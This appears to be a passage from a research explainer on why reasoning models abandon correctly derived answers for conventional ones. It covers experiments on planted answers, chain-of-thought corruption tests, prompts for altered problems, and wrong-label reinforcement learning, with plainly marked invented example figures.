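All four methods shortened the traces, but none brought the relative gap close to the level achieved by deleting the question, and two widened it. The researchers conclude that the guess still had an influence. The absolute gap shrank under every method; with imitation, for example, it fell from 294 tokens to 121. On AIME 2024, imitation cut accuracy from 63.3% to 50.0% and still left a relative gap of 34.9%.

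An experimental rule based on the attention finding did better on letter counting. It stopped the trace when attention to the question became unusually high and reduced the gap to 9.4%, with accuracy at 72.9%. The researchers call the rule preliminary because the right layer and threshold are hard to choose.

### A stated answer that outweighs the working

A simpler reason a model might abandon a derivation is that another answer appears later in the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia tested how strongly a closing line such as "The answer is 30" affects a model reading a finished solution. In the main experiment, described earlier, Qwen2.5-3B repeated a wrong closing answer in 63% of trials even though the steps above it were correct.

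Despite its small size, Qwen2.5-3B could often work out the result from the steps. When Garcia deleted the closing line, the model answered 58% of 200 problems correctly, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. Adding a more strongly worded wrong line led it to repeat the wrong answer in 87% of trials.

The effect varied widely between models. In the table, "plain" and "strong" are two versions of the test, and the strong version ends with a more forceful line.

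| Model | Version | Gave the correct answer | Repeated the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Strong | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Strong | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong | 52% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Plain | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 41% | 59% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Plain | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plain | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Plain | 94% | 1% |

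Within the Qwen2.5 family, on the plain version, the rate fell from 59% to 6% to 1% as model size increased. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Phi-4 repeated the wrong answer five times as often as the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B also depends on Garcia's decision to ignore the stray minus sign that the model often put before its answers. Counting only exact matches gives 30%, although the share of correct answers is zero either way. He tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so we can't extend these results to the frontier models of 2026.

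Instruction training does not seem to be the main cause. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, repeated the wrong answer in 90% of trials.

#### Crossing the working with the closing line

To compare the two influences, Garcia combined correct and corrupted working with correct and wrong closing lines.

| Working | Closing line | Qwen2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
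| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The closing line mattered more than the steps before it. But when the closing line was wrong, correct steps raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 2% to 40%. When the line was correct, the steps made almost no difference, perhaps because the model didn't need them.

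The position of a wrong answer also affects how often the model repeats it. In 100 plain-version problems, Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came as the last step, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. This may be because a number in a header looks less like the result of the working. Still, the difference suggests that the 30 printed in the reversed shirt problem should influence the model's answer less than a 30 the model writes near the end of its own trace.

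#### From planted answers to overrides

A test closer to an override uses the model's own reasoning. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B write solutions, then gave them back with a wrong final line. The model repeated the wrong answer in 69% of trials, about as often as with solutions it hadn't written.

Even there, the experimenter supplied the wrong answer. The experiment can explain how a conventional answer already in the trace becomes the final answer, but not why a model would write it unprompted. A planted answer doesn't always become the final one, either. In the misleading-hint test by Zhou and colleagues, models that kept reasoning after a planted wrong number usually returned to the correct one.

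Garcia also forced an answer after each step of the model's own solution. After the first step, the forced answer was correct for only 3.5% of the problems that Qwen2.5-3B eventually solved. He takes this as evidence that the model does not fix its answer early and then generate reasons for it. This inference is reasonable for correct answers, but the measure ignores wrong ones. A model could have $30 as its forced answer from the start, derive $40 and then return to $30, and this would not count as early commitment.

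### Why this limits studies that corrupt reasoning

Researchers often test whether a model uses its written reasoning by planting errors in some steps and measuring how far accuracy falls. If errors in the last steps lower accuracy the most, they may conclude that those steps contain the most important computation. But the effect of a closing answer suggests that the model may instead have copied its answer from a line that the errors changed.

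Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of GSM8K solutions by swapping arithmetic operations and adding one to numbers. He then repeated the test after removing the closing answer. These accuracies are for Qwen2.5-3B, from 100 solutions with the closing answer and 300 without it.

| Part corrupted | With closing answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
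| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

With the closing answer in place, only the last third seems to matter. Without it, the same damage to the last third causes a drop of 4 points instead of 76, and the middle third becomes the most sensitive. A researcher who ran the test only with the closing answer in place would draw the wrong conclusion about where the computation happens.

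Results on a separate set of 60 problems support the same explanation. Their solutions introduced the important quantities early and did not restate the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third of the solution lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it to 70.0%. So corruption can reveal real dependence on the steps when the solution doesn't end with an answer the model can copy.

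Removing a line has side effects. Garcia first replaced the closing answer with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen2.5-7B then put a wrong minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, its accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%. He therefore looked separately at 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the closing answer. On those, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the closing answer and by 10.5 points without it. Corruption clearly did more damage when the closing answer was present, but this is weaker evidence than the test on Qwen2.5-3B because Garcia chose the problems by their results.

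Garcia followed the procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, but used different models and had neither the original code nor the data. His result therefore casts doubt on the method but doesn't show that the 2023 findings were wrong. He recommends that any such study test the model on the question alone, record where the solution states its answer, and corrupt every part of the solution in turn. Recording where the answer appears is the most important check for someone investigating overrides, because a sentence that looks like part of the reasoning may affect the model's answer only through the number it contains.

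### A correct solution the model does not recognise

A model might also abandon a correct derivation because it cannot tell that the derivation is correct. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif examined this in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* by giving models the true solution partway through their reasoning.

The researchers tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Each model first worked on AIME 2024 problems in the usual way. The researchers divided each trace into "thoughts" wherever the words "Wait" or "Alternatively" appeared. They then made copies of the trace, cutting the first before any reasoning, the second after one thought, and so on to the end. They added the full reference solution to the end of each copy as if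 the model had written it, introduced it with "Okay, so" or "Alternatively," and let the model continue.

All the models often wrote long continuations in which they doubted or dropped the solution, whereas a model that recognised it should have finished soon afterwards. Their length depended heavily on the problem. On four problems, the Llama model needed fewer than about 2,000 further tokens to give the correct answer. On the others it wrote much more, even when it finally accepted the solution. On one hard problem, none of the models reached the correct answer with confidence.

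The researchers saw the hoped-for pattern only twice. In one case, the model consistently accepted the solution after completing 17 thoughts of its own, and its continuations became short and stable. It may have needed that preparation to follow the argument. If so, its earlier failures happened because it did not yet understand the argument, rather than because of a fixed inability to recognise the answer.

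The study is preliminary and presents its results mainly through examples and plots, without an overall rate of rejection. Its method also allows other explanations for the rejections. The word "Alternatively" introduces what follows as one more option, so it is reasonable for a model to go on to compare options. A reference solution may also skip steps that the model would normally write out.

A larger difference is that an override begins with a result the model derived and adopted, whereas in this experiment the model was given a solution and often never adopted it. The researchers also inserted only correct solutions, so a high rejection rate could mean either that the model tends to reject any solution or that it specifically fails to recognise correct ones. To tell which, a tester would need to insert wrong solutions as well and compare the acceptance rates.

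Evidence from Phan and colleagues suggests that models have a hidden ability to detect errors, but this ability may be unreliable or may not influence the final answer.

### A diagnostic sequence

To investigate a particular override, a tester can combine these methods. The best version of the shirt problem to use is the one with a 20% discount, where the correct answer is $32 and the conventional $30 does not appear in the question. Suppose a model derives $32, gives it as the price, later writes that the answer is $30, and stops.

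1. **Check that the switch recurs.** Sample perhaps 20 continuations from just after the model adopts $32. If nearly all of them end with $32, there may be no stable cause to find.

2. **Edit the stated answer first.** This is the smallest intervention, since it leaves the question and the derivation alone, and a stated answer could distort the later tests. Cut the trace just after the line that gives $30. Make one copy with the line intact, one without it, and one in which $34 replaces $30, then continue each copy many times. If the model follows $34 as readily as $30, the position of the answer is enough to explain its pull. If it follows $30 but corrects $34, the familiar number has some extra influence. If it writes $30 again after the deletion, the line was not the source of the switch.

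3. **Test for an early guess.** Collect direct answers before any reasoning. If $30 is rare among them, an early guess is an unlikely cause. If it is common, go back to the point where the model adopted $32, delete the question and sample new continuations. A drop in the share that end with $30 supports the early guess, especially if a matched problem with no familiar answer shows no such drop. Shorter continuations alone do not support it. The tester should also delete the question after a wrong first answer, because the deletion may stop the model from correcting mistakes.

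4. **Test recognition separately.** In a new conversation, show the model its own working for $32 without the later switch, and ask whether the working is correct. Do the same with a flawed derivation of $30. If the model cannot tell them apart, poor recognition is a plausible cause. If it can, the knowledge was available but did not prevent the switch in the original trace.

With an open model, a tester can also train in a false or true guess, as Dang and colleagues did. This takes more work and changes the model, so it belongs at the end. The tester should also record which wrong answer the model gives, since accuracy alone cannot show whether the model returned to the guess. When a developer hides the trace, the tester cannot cut or edit it and has to rely on direct answers and the recognition test.

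If the model still switches after all these interventions, the cause may be something else, such as an objection to the result. In the Harry problem, the remark that feet cannot be negative gave the model a reason to reject −1 that did not depend on remembering 20. A tester can check this by deleting the objection but keeping the answer beside it, or by changing the problem so that a negative result makes sense. Several of these causes may also originate in training. For example, Dang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only final answers may encourage repeated checking, but they did not test the idea.

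The results are hardest to interpret when two causes act together. The following figures are invented. All the continuations start just after the line that states $30.

| Question | Line stating $30 | Continuations ending with $30 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 40% |
| Kept | Deleted | 15% |
| Deleted | Kept | 20% |
| Deleted | Deleted | 5% |

Deleting the line lowers the rate by 25 points, and deleting the question lowers it by 20. Deleting both lowers it by 35 points rather than the combined 45, so the two effects overlap and the tester cannot assign each cause its own share of the switches. The guess may have led the model to write the line, which then made the guess harder to abandon. In that case, deleting the line would prevent many of the switches even though the guess came first.

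## Writing prompts that let a model disagree with the expected answer

The easiest way to try to stop a model from abandoning its own derivation for the conventional answer is to change the prompt, which requires no retraining and no access to the reasoning trace. But an instruction that helps a model keep a correct answer it derived may also help it keep a wrong one. Conventional answers are usually right, so anyone writing such a prompt first has to decide how much evidence the model should need before rejecting one.

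### When a derivation should outweigh the accepted answer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a question has a widely accepted answer and one rival, and that the accepted answer is right for 95% of questions of this kind. If the rival is right, the model's derivation reaches it 90% of the time. If the accepted answer is right, a mistake still leads the derivation to the rival in a fraction f of cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a derived rival is right is

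(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × f).

The table shows what this means for 1,000 such questions.

| f | Derived rivals that are right | Derived rivals that are wrong | Probability that a derived rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 45 | about 1 | 98% |

The two answers are equally likely when the model's error rate f is about 4.7%, so the model should usually defer to the accepted answer at 10% and keep its own at 2%. A small model could easily exceed 4.7% on a long calculation, but its error rate on a single subtraction should be much lower.

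Repeating the derivation can help. If f is 10%, a second independent derivation that also reaches the rival answer raises the probability that the rival is right from 32% to 81%. However, two samples from the same model often share a mistake, in which case the second adds little evidence.

The 95% also has to apply to the question the model is answering. In the reversed shirt problem, $30 is the accepted answer only to the original exercise. The main reason to give $30 any weight is that the user may have mistyped the question, but a model that assumes a typo without evidence is showing input distrust.

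A prompt can change either side of the calculation. An accurate notice that half of the problems have a changed condition lowers the prior for the familiar answer from 95% to 50%, and a derived rival is then right 90% of the time even if f is 10%. A request to check the working may reduce f itself. An inaccurate notice does harm. If only 5% of the problems have a different answer and f is 10%, a model that always trusts its derivation gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, while one that always gives the accepted answer gets 50 wrong. (This assumes that every derivation ends in one of the two answers.)

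### Wordings that researchers have tried

Three studies from 2025 used altered problems to test prompts meant to let a model disagree with the expected answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* asked models to read the problem literally. *PHANTOM RECALL* combined rules against using remembered solutions with a final check. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, gave models an answer and told them not to trust it. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

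| Instruction | Part of the wording | Altered problems | Ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read literally | "please strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem" | +5 on average | −3 on average |
| Avoid remembered solutions, then verify | "NO external knowledge or memorized solutions" | +4.7 to +10.1 | Not reported |
| Doubt a supplied answer | "The reference answers may be incorrect and are for reference only" | −27 on average | Not reported |
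| Reject a supplied answer | "The reference answers are incorrect" | −58 on average | Not reported |

The two large losses occurred because the supplied answers were correct. None of the three studies tested simply telling the model that a familiar problem might have a changed condition, or inviting it to disagree with general opinion. The studies also scored only final answers, so a gain could mean that the model read the question better, made fewer ordinary mistakes or abandoned fewer correct derivations.

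### Taking the conditions literally

*Recitation over Reasoning* introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Each pair has a simple puzzle and a version with a small change that makes the usual solution fail. In one original puzzle, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water goes downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, and the question asks how long the return trip takes. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream, so it covers only 24 km and needs 2 hours to return at 12 km/h. OpenAI's o1 still added the boat's own speed to the current and answered 12 hours, the correct answer to the original puzzle.

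The researchers tested 25 model set-ups on the text problems, which scored 52 points lower on average on the altered versions. To test whether the models were treating the changes as typos, they added a prompt saying that the problems contained no errors and should be read literally. Scores on the altered problems rose in 23 of the 25 set-ups, but only o1 got above 40%. Suspected typos therefore seem to explain only a small part of the failure. Jang and colleagues found something similar with their notes about typos.

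The effect on ordinary problems varied more. With the prompt, o1 gained 11 points on altered problems and lost nothing on ordinary ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro also gained 11 points on altered problems, but its ordinary score fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. This model accounts for about half of the average loss on ordinary problems, which would be about 1.6 points without it.

Gemini's failures show how a model can take such an instruction too far. In one ordinary problem, a stranger proposes a game in which each player shows one side of a coin. She pays 3 yuan if both show heads and 1 yuan if both show tails, and the other player pays her 2 yuan otherwise. The question is whether the game is fair. With the literal-reading prompt, Gemini replied that the problem had no answer because fairness was undefined. It even claimed that the problem did not include the question of whether the game was fair.

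On the image problems, average scores rose by less than 4 points for altered images and did not change for ordinary ones. Individual models' scores changed much more, and not always in the same direction. GPT-4.5 gained 23 points on altered images and lost 14 on ordinary ones, while Amazon's Nova Pro lost 15 on altered images and gained 10 on ordinary ones.

#### Adding examples

The researchers also gave nine of the models worked examples. Putting the original problem and its solution before the altered version raised scores on altered problems by 5.2 points on average, or 12.5 points when combined with the literal-reading prompt. Using different altered problems as examples raised scores by 3.8 points with one example and 10.3 points with five. Even with the best of these methods, scores on altered problems stayed more than 30 points below scores on ordinary problems.

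Showing the model the original problem is hard in practice, because the user has to know in advance which familiar problem the model will confuse with the new one. Examples of other altered problems are easier to supply, and they indirectly signal that conditions may have changed. But the researchers report the effects of these examples only on altered problems. After seeing five trick questions, a model may start to treat unaltered problems as tricks too.

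Prompts made a larger difference on problems without a solution, such as which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. RoR-Bench has 32 such text problems, and none of the nine models scored above 14% on them without help. The literal-reading prompt raised scores by an average of 10.8 points, an example of another unsolvable problem raised them by 13.6, and the two together raised them by 27.3. GPT-4.5 went from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 3.1% to 11.3%. An example may help because it shows that "there is no solution" is an acceptable answer.

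Sometimes it is best to reword the problem itself. In an English version of the boat problem, o1 missed the change when the text said only "drifting" or only "floating", but noticed it when the text used both words. A user who knows which condition matters can state it twice, or spell out that the engine is off. Rewording makes the problem useless for testing overrides because it removes the difficulty, but in practice it may be safer than a general instruction to read everything literally.

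### Ruling out remembered solutions

*PHANTOM RECALL* contains 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. In one altered version, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended probability of a head-on collision is zero, because the ants all move the same way. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4, the solution to the usual version, and one wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction." A person might also suspect a typo, because the phrase is odd.

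The researchers' prompt guides the model through three stages:

1. **Understand.** Read the problem twice, identify the question and list the given information.
2. **Solve.** Show every step and check each one.
3. **Verify.** Confirm that the answer fits the question, check its units and format, and put it back into the original problem.

It also forbids remembered solutions, assumptions about missing information, and "standard" interpretations that the text does not state. If something is missing or ambiguous, the model may answer that it cannot solve the problem.

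This prompt raised the number of altered puzzles solved by each of five open models:

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% | 8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.2% | 38.3% | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% | 10 |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% | 15 |

The paper also mentions a gain of about 10% for closed models but doesn't break it down. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. OpenAI's o3 solved 89 of the 149 puzzles and GPT-4o solved 44, a gap three times as large as the biggest gain in the table.

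The researchers developed the prompt by finding failures and adding a rule against each one. They do not mention reserving a separate set of puzzles for the final test. If the 149 puzzles in that test also guided the wording, the prompt may do worse on new ones.

The rules could also hurt performance on ordinary problems. Many school exercises depend on facts they do not state, such as the number of days in a week, and a model that obeyed the ban on outside knowledge could not use them. The standard interpretation of a problem is also often the one its writer intended. Allowing the model to declare a problem unsolvable may prevent some guesses, but it also lets the model avoid problems it could have solved.

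The prompt's instruction to "re-read the original question" before finishing comes close to addressing lost answers. In earlier versions, models sometimes solved a problem correctly but then answered a slightly different question or used the wrong format. The researchers report that these mismatches became substantially less common after they added the instruction, but they give no figures and do not say how often models had switched to the conventional answer.

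### Warning a model about a supplied answer

Users often include an answer in the prompt, such as when they paste a textbook solution or ask whether a colleague's result is right. Wu and colleagues studied this with the 158 altered text problems from RoR-Bench and ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average accuracy was 28.2% with the problem alone and 84.8% with the correct answer added. They then added one of two warnings to the prompts that included the answer. The soft warning said the answer might be wrong and asked for independent reasoning. The hard warning falsely said the answer was wrong.

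| Model | Correct answer supplied | Soft warning | Hard warning | No answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.0% | 68.3% | 51.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.7% | 70.9% | 31.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 60.1% | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 43.7% | 7.2% | 25.9% |

The warnings clearly affected the models. With the soft warning, most still scored much higher than when they were given no answer, so they had not ignored the answer. With the hard warning, o3 scored well below what it achieved when given no answer. It seems to have avoided correct answers it would otherwise have reached, because the prompt had ruled them out.

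Wu and colleagues treat the remaining benefit as a sign of how strongly models depend on supplied answers. Under the soft warning, the benefit could also have a more favourable explanation. That warning says only that the answer may be wrong, so a model that checks a correct answer and keeps it has followed the prompt. Testing whether a warning helps a model resist the conventional answer would require supplying the wrong answer and measuring accuracy with and without the warning.

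In a separate test, the researchers did supply wrong answers, but without warnings. They attached the answer or reasoning from the original version of each problem to the altered version. They tested five models whose reasoning was visible.

| Supplied answer | Supplied reasoning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Conventional | 56.6% |
| Conventional | Correct | 41.4% |
| Conventional | Conventional | 8.1% |

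For comparison, the same five models averaged 28.6% when given no answer or reasoning. Correct reasoning therefore helped even when paired with a wrong answer, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 25.3% in that condition.

How a prompt presents the conventional solution seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 23.4% to 7.0% when Wu and colleagues attached the original answer and reasoning to the altered problem. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, its score on the same 158 problems rose from 22.7% to 28.4% when the original problem and solution appeared as a separate example. The experiments used different prompts and settings, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that it helps to say which problem a supplied answer belongs to. "The standard version of this problem has the answer $30" gives the model more useful information than "The reference answer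 is $30".

A trace may not show whether a warning worked. When Wu and colleagues supplied the correct answer without a warning, the models explicitly cited it in only 19.8% of responses on average, even though it greatly affected their accuracy.

Jeripity Venkata's study of misleading documents comes closer to the missing experiment, but it used factual questions and combined its warning with other instructions, so its results do not show what a warning alone does to a derived answer.

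### Asking the model to review its answer

A general request such as "check your answer" gives a model no information about what might be wrong. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Their experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why a review prompt needs testing before anyone relies on it.

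Later evidence is more mixed. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment, a request to reconsider turned some correct answers into wrong ones but raised a small model's accuracy overall. *PHANTOM RECALL* cites a 2023 study in which models were poor at finding errors but good at correcting them once given the errors' locations. That finding is a reason to tell the model exactly what to check.

A vague review prompt, such as "Are you sure?", could even cause an override. An early guess may still influence the model and lead it to change its answer, even though the working is correct.

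Putting the answer back into the problem is a more specific check. In the reversed shirt problem, 75% of $40 is $30, which matches the stated sale price. If the model switches to $30, the same calculation gives $22.50, which does not match. This check is much better than asking whether the answer looks reasonable, since $30 is a reasonable price for a shirt. It is less useful when the model has misread the condition it is checking against. In the boat problem, an answer of 12 hours would pass the check if the model still took the distance sailed to be 144 km.

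### A conjecture that most experts believed

In May 2026, an OpenAI model reached a conclusion that contradicted expert opinion on a well-known mathematical problem. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs, among n points in a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős found an arrangement in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

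OpenAI (2026) announced that the model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system with no special training for mathematics, and says it tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

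Nine mathematicians checked and published a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They write that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into trying to prove it. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

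Gowers also considers which hints would lead an expert to the proof, and his first is "Look for a counterexample". Choosing between a proof and a counterexample takes only one bit of information, but he argues that this hint is worth more because most mathematicians thought a counterexample unlikely. A prompt that asked for a counterexample would therefore have helped the model significantly, and even "prove or disprove" would have invited it to consider both.

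We don't know whether the prompt did either, because OpenAI's announcement does not include it. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the model's reasoning that calls a feature of the problem "a source of possible counterexamples". This shows that the model was considering that the conjecture might be false, but not what led it to do so. The model was not publicly available when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported the result, so outside researchers could not rerun it with a different prompt.

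The case shows that a model can reach and keep a conclusion that most experts would have rejected, but not how often it does so correctly. OpenAI does not say how many problems were in the collection or how many false disproofs the model produced. In terms of the Bayesian example, we know that one derived rival was right, but we don't know f.

Accepting the disproof was justified because mathematicians could check it. If a check lets very few false proofs through, f is tiny and a low prior matters much less. Gowers suggests that models can also reasonably spend more effort than people on statements that seem unlikely to be true. A prompt for an open problem could therefore ask the model to search for both a proof and a counterexample, but to claim neither until every step has passed a check.

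### Testing a prompt on altered and ordinary problems

A prompt based on these studies might read: "Answer the question as written. It may resemble a familiar problem with a different answer. Before you finish, put your result back into the stated conditions. If it fits, keep it, even if another answer is more familiar." Nobody has tested this wording. A tester could do so as follows:

1. Collect altered problems and ordinary ones. The ordinary set should include the unaltered originals and typical questions from the intended users.
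2. Settle the wording on one group of problems, then test it on another.
3. Run every problem with the new prompt, with no added instruction, and with a neutral instruction of similar length, such as a request to work carefully. Keep the model settings and token limit the same.
4. Sort the final answers into correct, conventional, other wrong answers and refusals. A refusal to answer a solvable problem is a cost of the prompt.
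5. Count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
6. Weight the results by how common altered problems are in actual use.

Marking the answers also needs care. *Recitation over Reasoning* used GPT-4o to compare answers with a key and had to instruct it not to question the key. Without that instruction, GPT-4o sometimes objected to the altered problem instead of marking the response. A person should therefore check a sample of the marks, especially where the tested model gave the conventional answer.

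The following results are invented.

| Problems | Correct without the prompt | Correct with the prompt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 altered | 120 | 140 | 30 | 10 | +10 points |
| 200 ordinary | 180 | 166 | 3 | 17 | −7 points |

On the whole test set, accuracy rises from 75% to 76.5%, so the prompt appears to help. But half of these problems are altered, which is unlikely to be true of real questions. If 5% of users' problems are altered, the expected change is

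0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 7 = −6.15 points.

The prompt would make the model about 6 points less accurate. It would break even only if about 41% of the problems were altered.

By the same calculation, using scores from *Recitation over Reasoning* and assuming 5% of problems are altered, the literal-reading prompt would raise o1's accuracy by about 0.7 points and lower Gemini 2.0 Pro's by about 35. A prompt that is safe for one model may therefore be a bad choice for another. The ordinary problems in that study were puzzles, so the figures could differ for everyday questions.

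When altered problems are rare, most of the testing effort should go into ordinary ones. In the invented trial, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±6 points for the altered problems and ±4 for the ordinary ones. When each result is weighted by how common that type of problem is, the altered problems add only about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate, while the ordinary ones add about 4.

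A prompt can raise accuracy on altered problems without preventing overrides. Suppose that, without the prompt, 130 of the 200 altered traces first adopt the correct answer and 10 of those end with the conventional one. With the prompt, 150 first adopt the correct answer and 10 of those end with the conventional one. If all the remaining traces end wrong, these numbers produce the rise from 120 to 140 correct answers. The override rate barely changes, from 7.7% to 6.7%, so the improvement would come mostly from the model reaching the correct answer more often.

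## Checking and changing the training

A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it cannot remove a wrong answer the model learned in training. Reinforcement learning can teach a wrong answer directly if the answer key contains an error, because the reward program only compares each final answer with the key.

### What a wrong label rewards

Suppose a geometry problem's correct answer is 24, but its label, the answer recorded in the key, is 48. A model attempts the problem sixteen times, ending with 24 in fourteen attempts and with 48 in two. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so under the GRPO formula given earlier, each attempt that ends with 48 has an advantage of about +2.65 and each that ends with 24 has about −0.38. Training therefore makes 48 more probable. Once half of the attempts end with 48, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the penalty on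 each correct attempt has more than doubled.

One of the two rewarded attempts may have reached 48 through a false step, such as doubling a number twice, while the other may have derived 24 correctly and then written 48. Both earn the same positive advantage, so in the second case GRPO rewards the switch from 24 to 48. Meanwhile, the correctly labelled problems keep rewarding sound algebra, so the model can become better at deriving 24 while also becoming more likely to write 48.

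If none of the sixteen attempts had ended with 48, every reward would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Under this method, a wrong label does damage only when the model sometimes produces that wrong answer by chance.

### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

A real case with these two numbers appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the company published its test results for the model. During training, the model worked on a problem about the area of a triangle, S, and reached the equation

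−(1/2)S = −12.

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the label was 48. In the printed excerpt, the model first writes 48, recalculates, confirms 24, and then gives 48 as its final answer. It follows this with "I keep writing 48 by accident." It writes in capital letters that the answer is 24, writes 48 again, and at one point attributes the error to a demon. Near the end it solves the equation correctly once more but still puts 48 in the answer box.

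Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing". The trace meets two of the conditions for an override, since the model derives 24 and repeatedly presents it as the answer before ending with 48. But nothing suggests that a reader would expect 48, so the case is a correct-answer loss and not a clear override. In the Harry problem, the model gave a reason for rejecting −1, but here it gives no argument for 48 and rejects the number almost every time it writes it.

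#### Tracing the 48

Anthropic used two tools to examine the model's activations for this transcript. The first, an attribution graph, traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers have matched to a concept or behaviour. The graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The second, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Given the activations at a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

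Both results support Anthropic's explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that this memory conflicted with its correct reasoning. They also fit the idea that the model guessed early, because the feature was active before the model had done any working. The evidence is more direct than the correlations between guesses and trace length described earlier, but it comes from a single transcript. A stronger test would be to switch the feature off and check whether the model stopped writing 48.

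The memory may not be the only cause of the later thrashing. After the first few lines, 48 appears many times in the trace, and a model tends to repeat an answer it has recently written. Deleting the lines that contain 48, as in the diagnostic sequence for the shirt problem, would show how much of the thrashing depended on them.

Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels. It does not say how many wrongly labelled problems produced no thrashing, so we can't estimate how likely a wrong label is to cause it. A model could also learn a wrong answer so thoroughly that it writes a false derivation for it and shows no conflict. A search for thrashing would miss such cases.

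#### Cases without a wrong label

Anthropic revised this explanation for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company found thrashing where no answer key was involved, such as on variable names in code. It now suggests that memorised sequences in general, not just memorised answers, can cause the behaviour.

The notes in *Answer Thrashing* transcribe two of the examples. In one, the model repeatedly writes "81.0 mW" although its working points to 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it tries to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault", which could not be a conventional answer to anything. In both cases, as with the triangle, the model recognises the error and repeats it anyway, so better recognition alone would not prevent it.

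Anthropic estimates that the behaviour occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts and was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 0.03%. In most cases the model recovered and gave the correct output. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty output, such as a list with no items. Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and does not expect it to be common outside training for either model.

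#### Sustained uncertainty in Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers a broader behaviour called sustained uncertainty. A judge model looked for training transcripts in which the model committed to an answer and then changed it at least ten times. The share of such transcripts never exceeded 4% for Opus 5, but it exceeded 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8. These figures are not comparable with the 0.01%, because they include repeated changes of answer from any cause.

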